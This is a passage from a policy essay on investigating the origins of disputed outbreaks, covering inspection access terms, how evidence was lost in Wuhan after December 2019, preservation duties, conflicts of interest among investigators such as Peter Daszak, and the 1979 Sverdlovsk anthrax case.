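Standing visas, fixed deadlines and inspections that go ahead unless a large majority objects would all work for a disputed outbreak. The BWC's 2001 draft protocol used several of these ideas. Searching a site for biological material is much harder.

Inspectors can watch for trucks removing a chemical arsenal, but a biologist can carry a virus out in a pocket or destroy it in a steam steriliser within an hour. Five days' warning would be ample time to do either. Biological investigators should therefore rely more on evidence that is harder to remove quickly, such as suppliers' invoices, genetic sequences that colleagues abroad have copied, and antibodies in the blood of people who were infected.

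Vaccine and weapons production can use the same equipment. This overlap matters less in an inquiry into an outbreak's origin than in a search for a secret weapons programme, because origin investigators mainly need to know whether a laboratory held the outbreak pathogen or a close relative.

That narrower question also helps protect commercial secrets. A company may object more strongly to biological sampling than to chemical sampling, because a competitor could grow the company's strain from a single swab. But once scientists have sequenced the outbreak pathogen, the company could compare that sequence with its own stored sequences in front of the investigators and reveal only close matches. This would miss unsequenced samples and deleted records, so investigators would still need to test samples from some freezers themselves.

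Patient privacy is a reasonable concern, but a government can also use it as an excuse to withhold records. Investigators rarely need names, and the joint study team in Wuhan asked for anonymous entries. Hospitals can replace the names with codes, and an independent doctor could then compare a random sample of entries with the original files.

The inventory is the hardest part of nuclear inspections to reproduce for biology. The IAEA grew suspicious of North Korea because it could compare the country's declaration with physical traces. No international declaration records who holds which pathogens, and counting vials would prove little because microbes multiply. Investigators would have to use a laboratory's own freezer lists, which are more credible if an outside body received copies before the outbreak.

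### Minimum terms, and the price of refusal

A standing access agreement for disputed outbreaks would need at least these terms:

- *Scope.* It covers any outbreak of unexplained origin, without an accusation, and applies to private as well as state sites.
- *Entry.* Named experts hold visas in advance, and their equipment has clearance.
- *Deadlines.* The team reaches patients and suspected animal sources within a day or two of arrival, and laboratories within a few days. It can stay for weeks, since 84 hours is too short to trace an outbreak.
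- *A vote to stop.* The mission goes ahead unless a large majority of members objects within hours, with the countries involved excluded.
- *Preservation.* The host keeps samples and records intact from the moment it receives notice.
- *Records.* The team can copy coded patient data, freezer lists, notebooks and staff health records.
- *Interviews.* Staff can speak in private, and the host promises not to punish them.
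- *Samples.* The team takes its own, leaves duplicates and sends the rest to at least two laboratories abroad.
- *Managed access.* The host may protect unrelated secrets, but must answer the team's question in another way.
- *Reporting.* The final report lists everything the host refused.

The terms on private interviews, sampling and length of stay go beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention, so governments would probably resist them most. Some countries would also have to change their laws. In the United States, for example, if the owner of a private site refuses an OPCW inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant to carry it out, and a separate one for each owner.

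The penalties for refusing access could follow those for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the International Peace Institute, OPCW members can suspend a country's rights, recommend collective measures against it and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Assad kept his remaining weapons hidden. Trade sanctions would hurt more, but imposing them on a country during an epidemic could worsen the outbreak and lead other governments to conceal their own outbreaks.

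Rewards for cooperation, which NTI left as an open question in its plan for the Joint Assessment Mechanism, may therefore be more practical. Members could promise emergency money, early supplies of vaccines and limits on travel bans to any country that opens its sites on time. This would appeal most to poorer countries. A large country with its own vaccine industry would give up much less by refusing, and is also more likely to have the laboratories investigators would want to see.

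## How evidence is lost and what preserving it requires

Investigators who enter a site can study only what is still there. In Wuhan, some evidence disappeared within days of the first report, and officials never collected other evidence. Some survived, but investigators could not get access to it for years.

### What perishes first

The table gives rough survival times for a respiratory virus like the one that causes COVID-19. Day 0 is 31 December 2019, when Wuhan's health authority reported the pneumonia cluster. Day 380 is 14 January 2021, when the international team arrived.

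| Evidence | After 5 days | After 30 days | After 380 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live animals at the suspected source | Only if officials stop traders from selling or slaughtering them; supplier farms probably still have stock | Farm animals, unless the owners have culled them | Mostly different animals |
| Virus on surfaces and in drains | Yes, unless cleaners have been thorough | Traces | Only in stored swabs |
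| Virus in patients' airways | In recent cases | In a few people | Only in stored samples |
| Antibodies in the first people infected | Yes, a few weeks after infection | Yes | Often, but they no longer show when the infection happened |
| Blood that hospitals and blood banks stored before the outbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the bank has discarded it |
| Laboratory notebooks, freezer lists and staff health records | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the laboratory kept them |
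| Databases and camera footage | Yes | Databases yes; new recordings have often replaced the footage | Databases, if someone kept a copy |
| Memories | Detailed | Vague about dates | An outline, mixed with what people have since read and heard |

Investigators have to sample animals and surfaces quickly because nobody can stop that evidence from decaying or dispersing. Frozen blood and laboratory records can last for decades, so their survival depends on whether the holder decides to keep them.

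WHO staff were in Wuhan on day 20, when a fair amount of evidence remained, but they had come to learn how the disease was spreading and how officials were responding. The World Health Assembly requested an origin study around day 140, and WHO and China agreed on its terms on day 213. After quarantine, the international team reached its first site on day 395. By then, the most useful evidence left in the city was frozen samples and records.

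### The market and its animals

Accounts differ on when cleaning of the Huanan market began. According to SAGO's 2025 report to WHO, local officials took the first swabs on 30 December 2019, experts from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention followed the next day, and the authorities closed the market for disinfection at midnight on 1 January. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*, an early study of the outbreak, dates the start of disinfection to 30 December. If that date is right, cleaners may have reached some stalls before anyone had swabbed them.

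Closing the market was a reasonable health measure, since people who worked there were falling ill. But officials can sample a market first without much delay, and Chinese officials had done so before. After SARS reappeared in Guangdong at the end of 2003, the authorities ordered the civets and raccoon dogs in one market destroyed and swabbed them during the cull. Of 18 animals, 14 had the virus. In January 2014, researchers in Guangzhou swabbed four poultry markets immediately before traders removed the birds, after the removal, and again after disinfection, as *Effect of Live Poultry Market Closure on Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Activity* describes.

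Officials took 457 animal samples at the Huanan market between January and March 2020, and none contained the virus. The samples came from stray cats, dogs, rats and weasels, and from the carcasses of rabbits, hedgehogs, badgers and other species. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023) reports that the animals tested did not include raccoon dogs, whose DNA was later found in the market swabs.

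It is therefore fairly well documented that the animals were present and went untested, but only an inference that someone removed them to hide the source of the outbreak. Traders may simply have sold their stock or taken it with them. They also had a reason to hide the animals that was unrelated to a virus, because selling live wild animals there was illegal. Officials had already fined three of the market's business owners for doing so, according to records cited in *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*.

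Efforts to trace the market's animals to the farms that supplied them also stalled. China suspended the wildlife trade in late January 2020 and banned the eating of most wild land animals a month later. These measures protected public health but gave farmers a strong reason to get rid of their stock.

The virus became harder to detect on surfaces over the following weeks. *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter* reports 27 positives among 515 samples on 1 January and 3 among 70 on 12 January. In *What we can and cannot learn from SARS-CoV-2 and animals*, Débarre (2023) counts one positive among 27 samples from inside the market on 20 February and none among the 52 that officials took there afterwards. The collectors chose different stalls on each visit, so these figures do not measure the rate of decay.

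Animal DNA lasted longer than the virus. One swab from 12 January, eleven days after the closure, contained a lot of raccoon dog DNA but barely any virus. Débarre argues that even the swabs from 1 January were taken too late to show which species had shed the virus, because so many infected people had been in the market by then. Investigators would have had to test the animals themselves to settle that question.

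### Early patient samples and stored blood

On 3 January 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories that lacked the proper authorisation to destroy their samples of the new disease or hand them over to designated institutions. In May 2020, an official confirmed the order and said it was for biosafety. That is plausible, because ordinary hospital laboratories should not be storing an unidentified and possibly lethal pathogen. Nobody outside China knows how many samples the laboratories destroyed and how many they handed over.

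Jesse Bloom, a biologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, raises the possibility in *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data Sheds More Light* (2021) that the order partly explains why so few early genetic sequences exist. In *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree* (2025), he found that scientists had sequenced the virus from only 13 patients who fell ill before 31 December 2019. Twelve of the 13 had worked at or visited the Huanan market, compared with 33 per cent of all known December patients. An innocent explanation is that doctors were looking hardest for patients with a link to the market. Whatever the cause, the surviving sequences are a skewed sample of the early outbreak.

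Blood stored in Wuhan was preserved long enough to be tested. The city's blood bank kept donors' samples for two years in case of legal disputes, so it could have started discarding those from October 2019 in October 2021. The joint WHO-China study had recommended testing the samples in both Chinese and foreign laboratories. Chinese scientists then tested 43,850 samples from 32,484 donors and reported in 2022 that none contained antibodies to SARS-CoV-2.

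That result limits how far the virus could have spread unnoticed. If a survey of 32,484 people finds no cases, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 10,800 (the usual 95 per cent limit). In a city of 11 million, about 1,000 people could still have had antibodies, even if the donors were typical of the population and the test never missed an infection. So the blood samples are good evidence against a large hidden epidemic in the autumn of 2019, but they could easily have missed the first few dozen cases. Foreign laboratories could check the result if the blood bank has kept the samples.

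### The Wuhan Institute of Virology's database

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a partly public online database describing more than 20,000 samples, mostly from bats. Amateur investigators who studied website monitoring records found that it went offline on 12 September 2019. It seems to have come back intermittently before disappearing for good in early 2020. Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's research on bat coronaviruses, told journalists that the institute had taken the database down for security reasons after hacking attempts.

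The database's disappearance is well documented, but the reason for it is not. Critics point out that the institute could have given WHO copies without putting the database back online. But the date fits poorly with an attempt to cover up a known outbreak. One genetic study that SAGO cites in its report to WHO estimates that the first person caught the main early strain around 18 November 2019 (range 23 October to 8 December). The database first went down about six weeks before the start of that range. The timing is not conclusive either, because such estimates depend on the same skewed set of early sequences.

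Nobody outside the institute can say whether the database contained anything relevant. Laboratories hold unpublished material for years for innocent reasons. From about 2013, the institute had a bat sample containing one of the virus's closest known relatives. It published part of that relative's genetic sequence in 2016 and the nearly full sequence only in January 2020. A complete copy of the database from 2019 would show whether any closer relatives were recorded there, but it could not rule out samples that the institute had never entered.

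### The sequences removed from an American archive

In March 2020 researchers at Wuhan University uploaded partial virus sequences to the Sequence Read Archive, a public repository run by the US National Institutes of Health. The sequences came from a study of a new diagnostic test and included some from swabs of 45 outpatients with suspected COVID-19. In June the researchers asked the archive to withdraw the data, and it did.

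Bloom noticed the gap in 2021 because another paper had listed everything the archive held on the virus as of 30 March 2020. Of the 282 entries, 241 belonged to a project that the archive no longer showed. He guessed that copies might remain on the Google servers that the archive also used, and downloaded 97 of the 99 files he wanted from there. Other people had saved the remaining two. He used these files to reconstruct partial viral sequences from 13 of the outpatients.

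The Chinese side has given two explanations for the removal. In their request to remove the data, the researchers wrote that they were updating the data and submitting them to another website. In July 2021, after Bloom made his findings public, a Chinese health official said the journal had accidentally removed a statement about where to find the data, so the researchers thought they should remove the data too. Bloom considers the two explanations incompatible, and notes that the data did not appear on another website until that July.

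The archive was partly at fault for the loss. According to Débarre and Hensel (2025), in *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data*, it deleted the withdrawn files when it should only have hidden them from searches. The researchers who had submitted the files had also published the mutations they found in a table in their paper, though hardly anyone noticed it. This makes it less likely that they wanted to hide the results.

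The sequences may also matter less than they first seemed to. Débarre and Hensel found that the researchers had recorded a collection date of 30 January 2020 for all the outpatient samples. By then, other scientists had collected hundreds of samples that yielded full sequences. Bloom replies that the date may be approximate. The same researchers gave a single date to a set of control samples that, according to their paper, came from a period of up to three months. A record signed on the day of each swab would have settled the dispute over the date.

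### The market data on GISAID

GISAID is a database where laboratories share virus sequences under rules that protect contributors' right to publish first. In June 2022 China CDC uploaded raw genetic data from swabs taken at the Huanan market more than two years earlier. The data stayed hidden until 30 January 2023, when part of it became public without announcement.

Débarre came across the files on 4 March, and she and her colleagues downloaded them. According to the group's account, *Analysis and interpretation of metagenomic data from the Huanan market* (2023), they contacted a Chinese author of the original study on 9 March, who told them they could do their own analysis. On 10 March they told the same author that they had found animal DNA. On 11 March the data disappeared from public view at the request of the scientists who had submitted them.

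GISAID's *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) explains the withdrawal by saying that records routinely become invisible while contributors update them, and that a journal's reviewers had asked China CDC for more and better data. The later release is consistent with this. On 29 March China CDC released data for 172 samples, whereas the group had been able to download data for only 49. The timing is still suspicious, and the animal DNA may have prompted the withdrawal, but the data were more complete when they returned to public view after 18 days.

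The two sides also disagree about whether the group broke GISAID's rules, which require users to make their best efforts to collaborate with the scientists who produced the data. The group says it offered to collaborate on 11 March. GISAID says the Chinese scientists reported being told only that the group intended to publish. After the group posted its analysis, GISAID temporarily suspended the group's access while it investigated the complaint (GISAID 2023).

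GISAID's rules have a sound purpose, because scientists who expect others to publish first may stop sharing data. However, China CDC had the data throughout the joint study and for most of SAGO's first term. Investigators need a way to see evidence early while leaving the credit for publication to those who collected it.

### When a preservation duty should start and end

The IHR do not require a government to preserve evidence of an outbreak's origin. The international rules on civil aviation accidents, by contrast, have for decades required the country where an aircraft crashes to protect the evidence and keep the wreckage safe for as long as investigators need it.

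In an outbreak, the duty to preserve evidence should start when a local health authority first looks into an unexplained cluster of severe illness. A duty that began only at WHO's request would have come too late for the Huanan market, which officials entered on 30 December, the day before WHO heard of the cluster. At first, laboratories, hospitals, blood banks and farms in the area would only have to stop routine disposal, and officials would have to swab a suspected site before cleaning it. The duty would lapse if doctors found an ordinary cause.

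If investigators do not arrive quickly, the duty to preserve records has to last for years. A one-year duty starting on 31 December 2019 would have expired about two weeks before the international team arrived in Wuhan. Five years, renewable while an inquiry remains open, would be a more sensible minimum, and the duty should cover records from well before the outbreak as well as new ones.

The list of items should follow the table above, except for animals. Nobody can keep a market full of animals alive for investigators, so the duty would be to record their species and supplier, take swabs and blood, and only then cull them. Blood matters because antibodies can show a past infection even after the virus has gone.

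### Samples and files that others can check

Each sample should be split into three parts if there is enough of it. The host laboratory works on the first part, the second stays in the country under seal, and the third goes to a laboratory abroad that both sides trust. Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland already stores pathogens that countries voluntarily share with WHO, although some governments might prefer a laboratory in their own region. The foreign laboratory would not open its part unless the host consented or an agreed panel ordered it to. This restriction would also address the fear that companies abroad might profit from a country's samples.

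<br>

A hospital without a secure laboratory can meet biosafety requirements without destroying a sample, either by adding a chemical that kills the virus but leaves its genetic material readable or by transferring the sample to a laboratory that can store it safely. When a swab yields too little material to divide, the laboratory should sequence it at once and preserve the data.

Files are easier to protect because a computer can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters, from a file's contents. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can recover the file from the fingerprint. A laboratory could therefore send WHO the fingerprints of its freezer lists, notebooks and databases on the first day of an outbreak without revealing their contents. If investigators gained access a year later, they could recalculate the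 fingerprints to check whether anyone had altered the files. The laboratory would need to add random characters to very short files before fingerprinting them, since an outsider could otherwise guess the contents and test each guess.

A file's fingerprint shows that the file has not changed since the laboratory made the fingerprint, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. It also cannot restore a deleted file. For the most important records, a third party would have to hold an encrypted copy, with the key divided between the host and another institution so that neither could open the copy alone.

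Every sample and file also needs a chain of custody. For a swab, a form records who took it, where and when, then the seal number, storage temperature and signatures at every handover. Sending a copy of each form abroad on the same day would make it very hard to change a collection date later.

All this relies on the host's officials in the first days, so a government determined to cheat could leave items off the list. But it would have to decide what to hide before it knew what the evidence showed or what foreign laboratories might find. Dozens of hospital and laboratory staff would also know which items existed.

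### When a missing item counts against its holder

A preservation duty also changes what investigators can conclude from missing records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a particular laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of having caused an outbreak. If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that its freezer lists will be missing. If it did not, the chance is still 40 per cent, because laboratories lose records and directors resent being asked for them. Finding the lists missing then raises the probability that the laboratory was responsible only from 10 to about 14 per cent.

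Suppose that a duty to preserve records reduces the share of innocent laboratories that lose their lists to 5 per cent. Missing lists would then raise the probability of guilt to about 57 per cent. If the duty also made a guilty laboratory less likely to destroy its lists, so that they went missing only 30 per cent of the time, the probability would be 40 per cent. In both cases, missing lists are much stronger evidence of guilt than they were without the duty, because fewer innocent laboratories would have lost them.

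When evidence is missing, courts also ask whether the party had a duty to keep it, whether the party knew it mattered, whether the party acted deliberately, and whether other evidence can make up for its absence. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that when a state has exclusive control of its territory, its accuser may rely more freely on indirect evidence. But it drew no adverse conclusion when Britain refused to produce a naval document, citing secrecy.

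The penalties for losing evidence should therefore depend on how the loss happened. A laboratory that reports a broken freezer within a day and supplies the temperature log should face no penalty. If evidence is destroyed without explanation after the duty to preserve it has begun, the country should lose some of the money or travel protections it would receive for cooperating, and the investigators' report should name the missing item and describe what it could have shown.

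Even deliberate destruction of evidence may not reveal what the holder wanted to hide. Officials in Wuhan could have feared blame for an illegal wildlife trade, a laboratory accident or a slow response to the first patients. Missing animal records fit the first fear and missing laboratory records fit the second, so if every gap were proof of where the outbreak started, it would have started in both places.

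## How investigators are chosen and conflicts of interest handled

The scientists best able to interpret whatever evidence survives often have a stake in the answer. Few people know enough about bat coronaviruses to judge a laboratory's work on them, and many of those who do have collaborated with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded it or competed with it. An inquiry that includes them will face accusations of bias before it starts, but without their expertise it may overlook a crucial detail, such as an entry in a freezer list.

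### Kinds of conflict

Experts have a financial conflict of interest if their income or research budget depends on the investigation's result, and a professional one if their career or reputation does. If investigators found that a research accident caused the pandemic, governments would probably restrict work on dangerous viruses, which would leave many virologists worse off. Scientists who have campaigned for such restrictions also have a conflict, because the finding would vindicate them.

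An institutional conflict arises when experts review their own organisation or earlier work. Former members of the joint study, for example, sat on SAGO and assessed that study's conclusions. A national conflict arises when experts depend on a government that has already taken a side.

One person can have several of these conflicts. The Washington Examiner's *Trump COVID testing czar says WHO rejected US choices for origins investigation* reports that in 2020 the United States proposed three scientists for the joint study, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration. The NIH had paid for some of the coronavirus research in Wuhan, so its nominee would have had an institutional conflict. All three also worked for a president who had said the virus probably came from a Wuhan laboratory.

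### Peter Daszak's two inquiries

The best-documented dispute concerns Peter Daszak, a disease ecologist who ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people. He had worked with researchers in China for 16 years and belonged to a team that traced SARS to bats. According to Thacker's *Covid-19*, a news report in the medical journal *The BMJ*, EcoHealth had also passed about $600,000 of US government grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

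In February 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a letter in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They declared no competing interests. That November U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates health research, published emails showing that Daszak had organised the letter.

*The Lancet* published an addendum in June 2021. Times Higher Education reported that the journal acknowledged readers had questioned the original declaration, but accepted that people might differ over what counts as a competing interest. In his expanded statement, quoted by Fox News, Daszak said that his only pay was his EcoHealth salary and that the organisation took no money from the People's Republic of China. He also described EcoHealth's work on bat coronaviruses, which included making a small number of recombinant viruses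 (which combine genetic material from different strains).

By then Daszak had served on two inquiries into the origin of COVID-19. He was the only scientist from the United States on the joint study's international team. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had given WHO a conflict-of-interest statement that included his work with the Wuhan institute (*How The WHO's Hunt For Covid's Origins Stumbled In China*). WHO's spokesman said Daszak's experience was good for the team and did not amount to a conflict. The complaint about the letter is that its readers did not know about his ties, whereas WHO knew about them and appointed him anyway.

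The Lancet COVID-19 Commission ran the other inquiry. The journal's editor had asked the economist Jeffrey Sachs to lead the commission. Sachs set up 12 task forces and chose Daszak to chair the one on origins. The commission's *Task Force Statement* (2020) lists experience of working in China among the members' qualifications. The task force planned to examine ten hypotheses, three of which involved a laboratory. One of its two staff members worked for EcoHealth.

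Walsh (2023), in *The COVID Lab-Leak Theory, Jeffrey Sachs, and Peter Daszak*, reports that Sachs wanted to sit in on the task force's interviews. Its members refused because they wanted independence from their sponsor and had promised confidentiality to the people they interviewed, including a senior scientist at the Wuhan institute. Sachs then got the transcripts from someone at EcoHealth, and the members stopped work.

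Sachs had meanwhile confronted Daszak about an NIH grant that showed EcoHealth was involved in testing altered bat coronaviruses on mice in Wuhan. Daszak declined to give him the full proposal, citing a lawsuit. Daszak left his position as chair in June 2021. He says he stepped down, while Sachs says he demanded that Daszak leave.

The task force nominated Gerald Keusch of Boston University as its new chair. In early September *The Intercept* published documents that listed Keusch and three other members as partners on an EcoHealth grant proposal. On 15 September Sachs disbanded the task force, a day before Keusch was due to meet the journal's editor.

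### The case for including him

Daszak's defence is that the work that gave him his expertise also created his conflict of interest. Sachs had picked him because he knew China and its bat viruses. Daszak told Walsh that the best way to learn what was happening in a country was to ask people who had worked there. He argued that a rule against ties to the Wuhan institute would exclude many of the world's top experts on these viruses. According to Business Insider, one task force member also told *The Wall Street Journal* that the group had no conflicts that interfered with assessing the data.

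Critics such as Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist at Rutgers University, thought Daszak's ties should have disqualified him. A confirmed leak could have damaged EcoHealth's finances, his reputation and his field, and he had publicly dismissed the idea before either inquiry began.

Both sides have a point, but the defence supports consulting Daszak rather than appointing him. An inquiry can question a well-informed person at length without giving them a vote, let alone the chair. He could have explained how the Wuhan institute labelled its samples or what its grants covered, and others could then have decided how much weight to give his answers.

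Team members told The Wall Street Journal that the joint study's vote to call a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" was unanimous, so his absence from the team would not have changed the result, though it would have made the result harder to dismiss.

The case also shows that a declaration of interests can leave out relevant information. In September 2021, a group of online investigators published a leaked 2018 application in which Daszak asked the US Defense Department for money to create chimeric SARS-like viruses, which combine parts of different viruses. The department rejected the application, so a list of grants received would not have included it, but it would have been relevant to deciding whether he should judge a theory about altered viruses.

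### The host's influence on the joint study

The Wall Street Journal reported that the terms WHO negotiated with China in July 2020 gave China a veto over the international team. WHO's spokesman said China had played no part in the selection and had not objected to anyone. Both accounts can be true. If WHO knew that a rejection could delay the mission by months, it had a reason to avoid choosing anyone China might reject.

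WHO reviewed about 40 CVs. The three American nominees were a virologist who specialised in viruses that require high-security laboratories, a senior veterinarian and a medical epidemiologist. US officials said none of them received a call, and WHO said it could not take everyone. Nicole Malliotakis, a Republican congresswoman, claimed that China had vetoed them, but no public evidence supports this. Leaving out the virologist was still a loss, because team members later said they lacked the expertise, mandate and access to investigate a possible laboratory leak.

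On the day of the flight to Wuhan, Chinese officials also stopped two team members from boarding because both had tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies, although they had repeatedly tested negative for the virus.

China's influence over the other half of the joint team was more direct. Many of the Chinese members reported to a government that had already ruled out a laboratory accident. International members said that foreign ministry officials had attended the meetings, while the ministry said that none of its officials belonged to the expert group. The two sides rated each hypothesis by a show of hands. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, said that "the politics was always in the room with us" (quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in ‘ugly’ meeting*).

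A Chinese scientist who thought a laboratory accident was possible would have had to say so in front of colleagues and perhaps officials. A secret ballot would have been easy to hold, and even the same result would have been more informative.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles the host's objections better. The OPCW circulates its list of inspectors, and a member can reject individuals before anyone knows where they might be sent. Once a member has notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from the team. The team for a challenge inspection also may not include nationals of the accusing or accused country. Under the joint study's terms, by contrast, China approved the names for a specific mission and supplied half of the joint team.

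### Selection methods compared

| Method | Who chooses | Check on conflicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSGM roster | Governments nominate; the Secretary-General picks the team | The Secretary-General's judgement | Experts may depend on the government that nominated them |
| Joint study, 2020 | WHO chose the international members, subject to China's agreement; China chose its own | Declarations to WHO | The country under examination approved the visitors |
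| SAGO | WHO, after an open call | Declarations to WHO and two weeks of public comment | The public comments without seeing the declarations |
| OPCW laboratories | The OPCW, on test results | Regular tests on samples of unknown content | Tests measure skill, so they work only where there is a known right answer |

When governments nominate investigators, they are more likely to accept a team drawn from the resulting list. But a government may not nominate a scientist who has annoyed its health ministry.

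WHO received more than 700 applications in its 2021 open call for SAGO members and proposed 26 people from 26 countries, according to Erasmus MC's *WHO unveils new 26-member panel to restart study of the pandemic’s origins* (2021).

U.S. Right to Know asked WHO to remove ten of the 26. According to Cullinan (2021), *WHO Wants More Diversity for SARS-CoV2 Origins Group, While US NGO Calls*, the organization objected to six people only because they had served on the joint study, and to others because they had disparaged the laboratory theory or worked with EcoHealth. It said, for example, that the laboratory of the Thai virologist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee was due to receive $1.07 million from an NIH grant to EcoHealth.

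The financial objection was the strongest because it was specific and anyone could check it. The objections about opinions were less even-handed. The group proposed Ebright as a replacement, although he had called the joint study a "charade". It also wanted more biosafety experts but objected to Kathrin Summermatter, who runs a biosafety centre in Bern. WHO still appointed most of the ten.

Four of them are on WHO's proposed list, issued in April 2026, for the group's second term: Summermatter, Wacharapluesadee, Christian Drosten and the Danish virologist Thea Fischer. Fischer is the only one who also served on the joint study. Wacharapluesadee and Isabella Eckerle of Geneva both belonged to the disbanded Lancet task force. Linfa Wang of Singapore, who is new to SAGO, co-wrote a 2005 paper on SARS-like viruses in bats with Daszak and Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan institute. None of this shows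 that they would judge unfairly, and it would be hard to assemble a group that understood bat viruses without including people with similar ties.

WHO gave the public little information to use in commenting on these names. Its notice gives each person's job and country of origin but not their funding or past collaborations. The notice also invites comments on "the two new individuals", although it lists 24 people, 16 of them new to SAGO. WHO treats the comments as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected or how WHO responded. By August 2026 the new group was in place with 25 members, according to Europa Press' *Una investigadora del ISCIII se incorpora al grupo asesor de la OMS*.

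The OPCW's method for choosing laboratories relies least on trust. Twice a year, the OPCW sends laboratories samples whose contents they do not know, and they have 15 days to report what they find. A laboratory needs good marks in three consecutive tests to be approved, and it fails a test if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there.

Nobody can test a committee's judgement about the origin of a pandemic in this way, because nobody knows the correct answer. But investigators could withhold information from each other for parts of the work. For instance, epidemiologists could decide which early patients had the disease without seeing where those patients lived or shopped, so they could not favour one theory, even unconsciously.

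### Remedies and their costs

Published declarations of interest are the easiest remedy. They should cover co-authors, rejected grant applications and public statements as well as income. Some good candidates will refuse, and checking the forms takes time. WHO took nine months to go from its second call for SAGO members to a proposed list, which would be far too slow during an outbreak. Checks on field team members therefore have to be done beforehand and updated yearly.

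Recusal lets a member step aside from one question and still work on the rest of an inquiry. WHO already does this when it gives vaccine advice. WHO's *Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE)* shows that members of a yellow fever working group recused themselves from individual recommendations. One had run a trial of smaller vaccine doses, so she took no part in the recommendation on those doses but stayed for the rest.

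Recusal is harder in an origin inquiry because the questions depend on each other. A member who sat out the discussion of laboratories could still argue that the market evidence was overwhelming, which would affect the laboratory rating just as much. Recusal works better for narrow tasks, such as auditing the records of an institute where the member has collaborators.

A chair from outside the field has no virology grants to protect, but Sachs's experience as chair is discouraging. Keusch said of his interventions, "Don't tell us, Mr. Macroeconomist, how to do the scientific work." Sachs also had his own opinions. He called the laboratory theory reckless in 2020 and later came to favour it. An outside chair would probably do better with written powers, including an agreed right to see interview records, and a scientific deputy whom the members trust. A retired judge might suit the job but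 would need weeks to learn the science.

With paired teams, two groups with opposed views would receive the same data, and each would have to answer the other's best arguments. The Lancet Commission ended up with a crude version. In its final report in September 2022, the commission said that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained possible and needed more investigation. Former members of its task force published their own report a month later, and one of them said they had found "overwhelming" evidence of natural spillover, although they accepted that a leak was possible. Readers could compare the two reports, but the groups had not worked together to identify exactly where they disagreed. Paired teams also need about twice as many experts, in a field that is short of them, and can make a question look evenly balanced when the evidence favors one side.

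Drawing names at random from a vetted pool makes it hard for anyone to fill a team with sympathetic experts. If 6 of 60 vetted experts privately favoured one side, a random team of ten would include three or more of them only about 5 per cent of the time. The draw would have to take place within each specialty, or the team might have four veterinarians and nobody who can interpret laboratory records. Random selection may also miss the best person for a particular outbreak, and it does not correct a bias that most of the pool shares.

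Minority reports take a few extra pages and perhaps an extra week. They let members disagree without blocking everyone else, and readers can judge the reasons. SAGO's experience suggests that dissenters should have to give reasons. In a 2022 footnote, SAGO explained why three members objected to further laboratory studies, but readers of its 2025 assessment could not tell why four members had withheld their names. A government could still instruct its scientist to dissent, but it would then have to supply an argument that other scientists could challenge.

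None of these remedies fully resolves the conflicts of interest of experts from the host country. Outside investigators need these experts because they know the hospitals, speak the language and often collected the first samples. The host's experts could present their data and attach a written response to the report, while only the outside investigators voted on the conclusions. China would probably have refused such terms in 2020, when it insisted on a joint study, and WHO would have had to decide whether a more independent team was worth the risk of not getting into Wuhan.

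## Investigating without official access: independent and open-source work

When a government keeps official investigators out, others can still investigate. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and foreign intelligence agencies have studied outbreaks whose sites and records they could not reach. Their clearest success, an investigation of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union, took fifteen years and depended partly on tissue samples that the secret police had failed to collect.

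### The Soviet account of Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin from an infected animal, and occasionally by eating contaminated meat or breathing in spores. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Ekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow.

The first Western report came in January 1980 from *Posev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt. It described an explosion at a military site and more than 1,000 deaths, a figure that later proved much too high. In March the Soviet government told the US embassy that people had eaten infected meat from the black market, as Connor recounts in *How the Russians poisoned their own* (1993). American intelligence blamed an accident at a biological weapons plant.

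Both explanations were plausible, because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock and animals had died south of the city that spring. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records that might have shown whether patients were infected through their intestines or their lungs.

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had questioned the yellow rain accusations, began asking to visit in 1983. His memo *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986) describes how he renewed the request through the head of the Pugwash Conferences, a network of scientists concerned with arms control. He was able to meet in Moscow with doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In 1988 two of them came to the United States and described 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form.

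Meselson wrote that year that there was no evidence of inhaled anthrax and that the American version needed careful review. He was wrong. He had seen only what the suspected government chose to show him, and his reputation made its account more believable.

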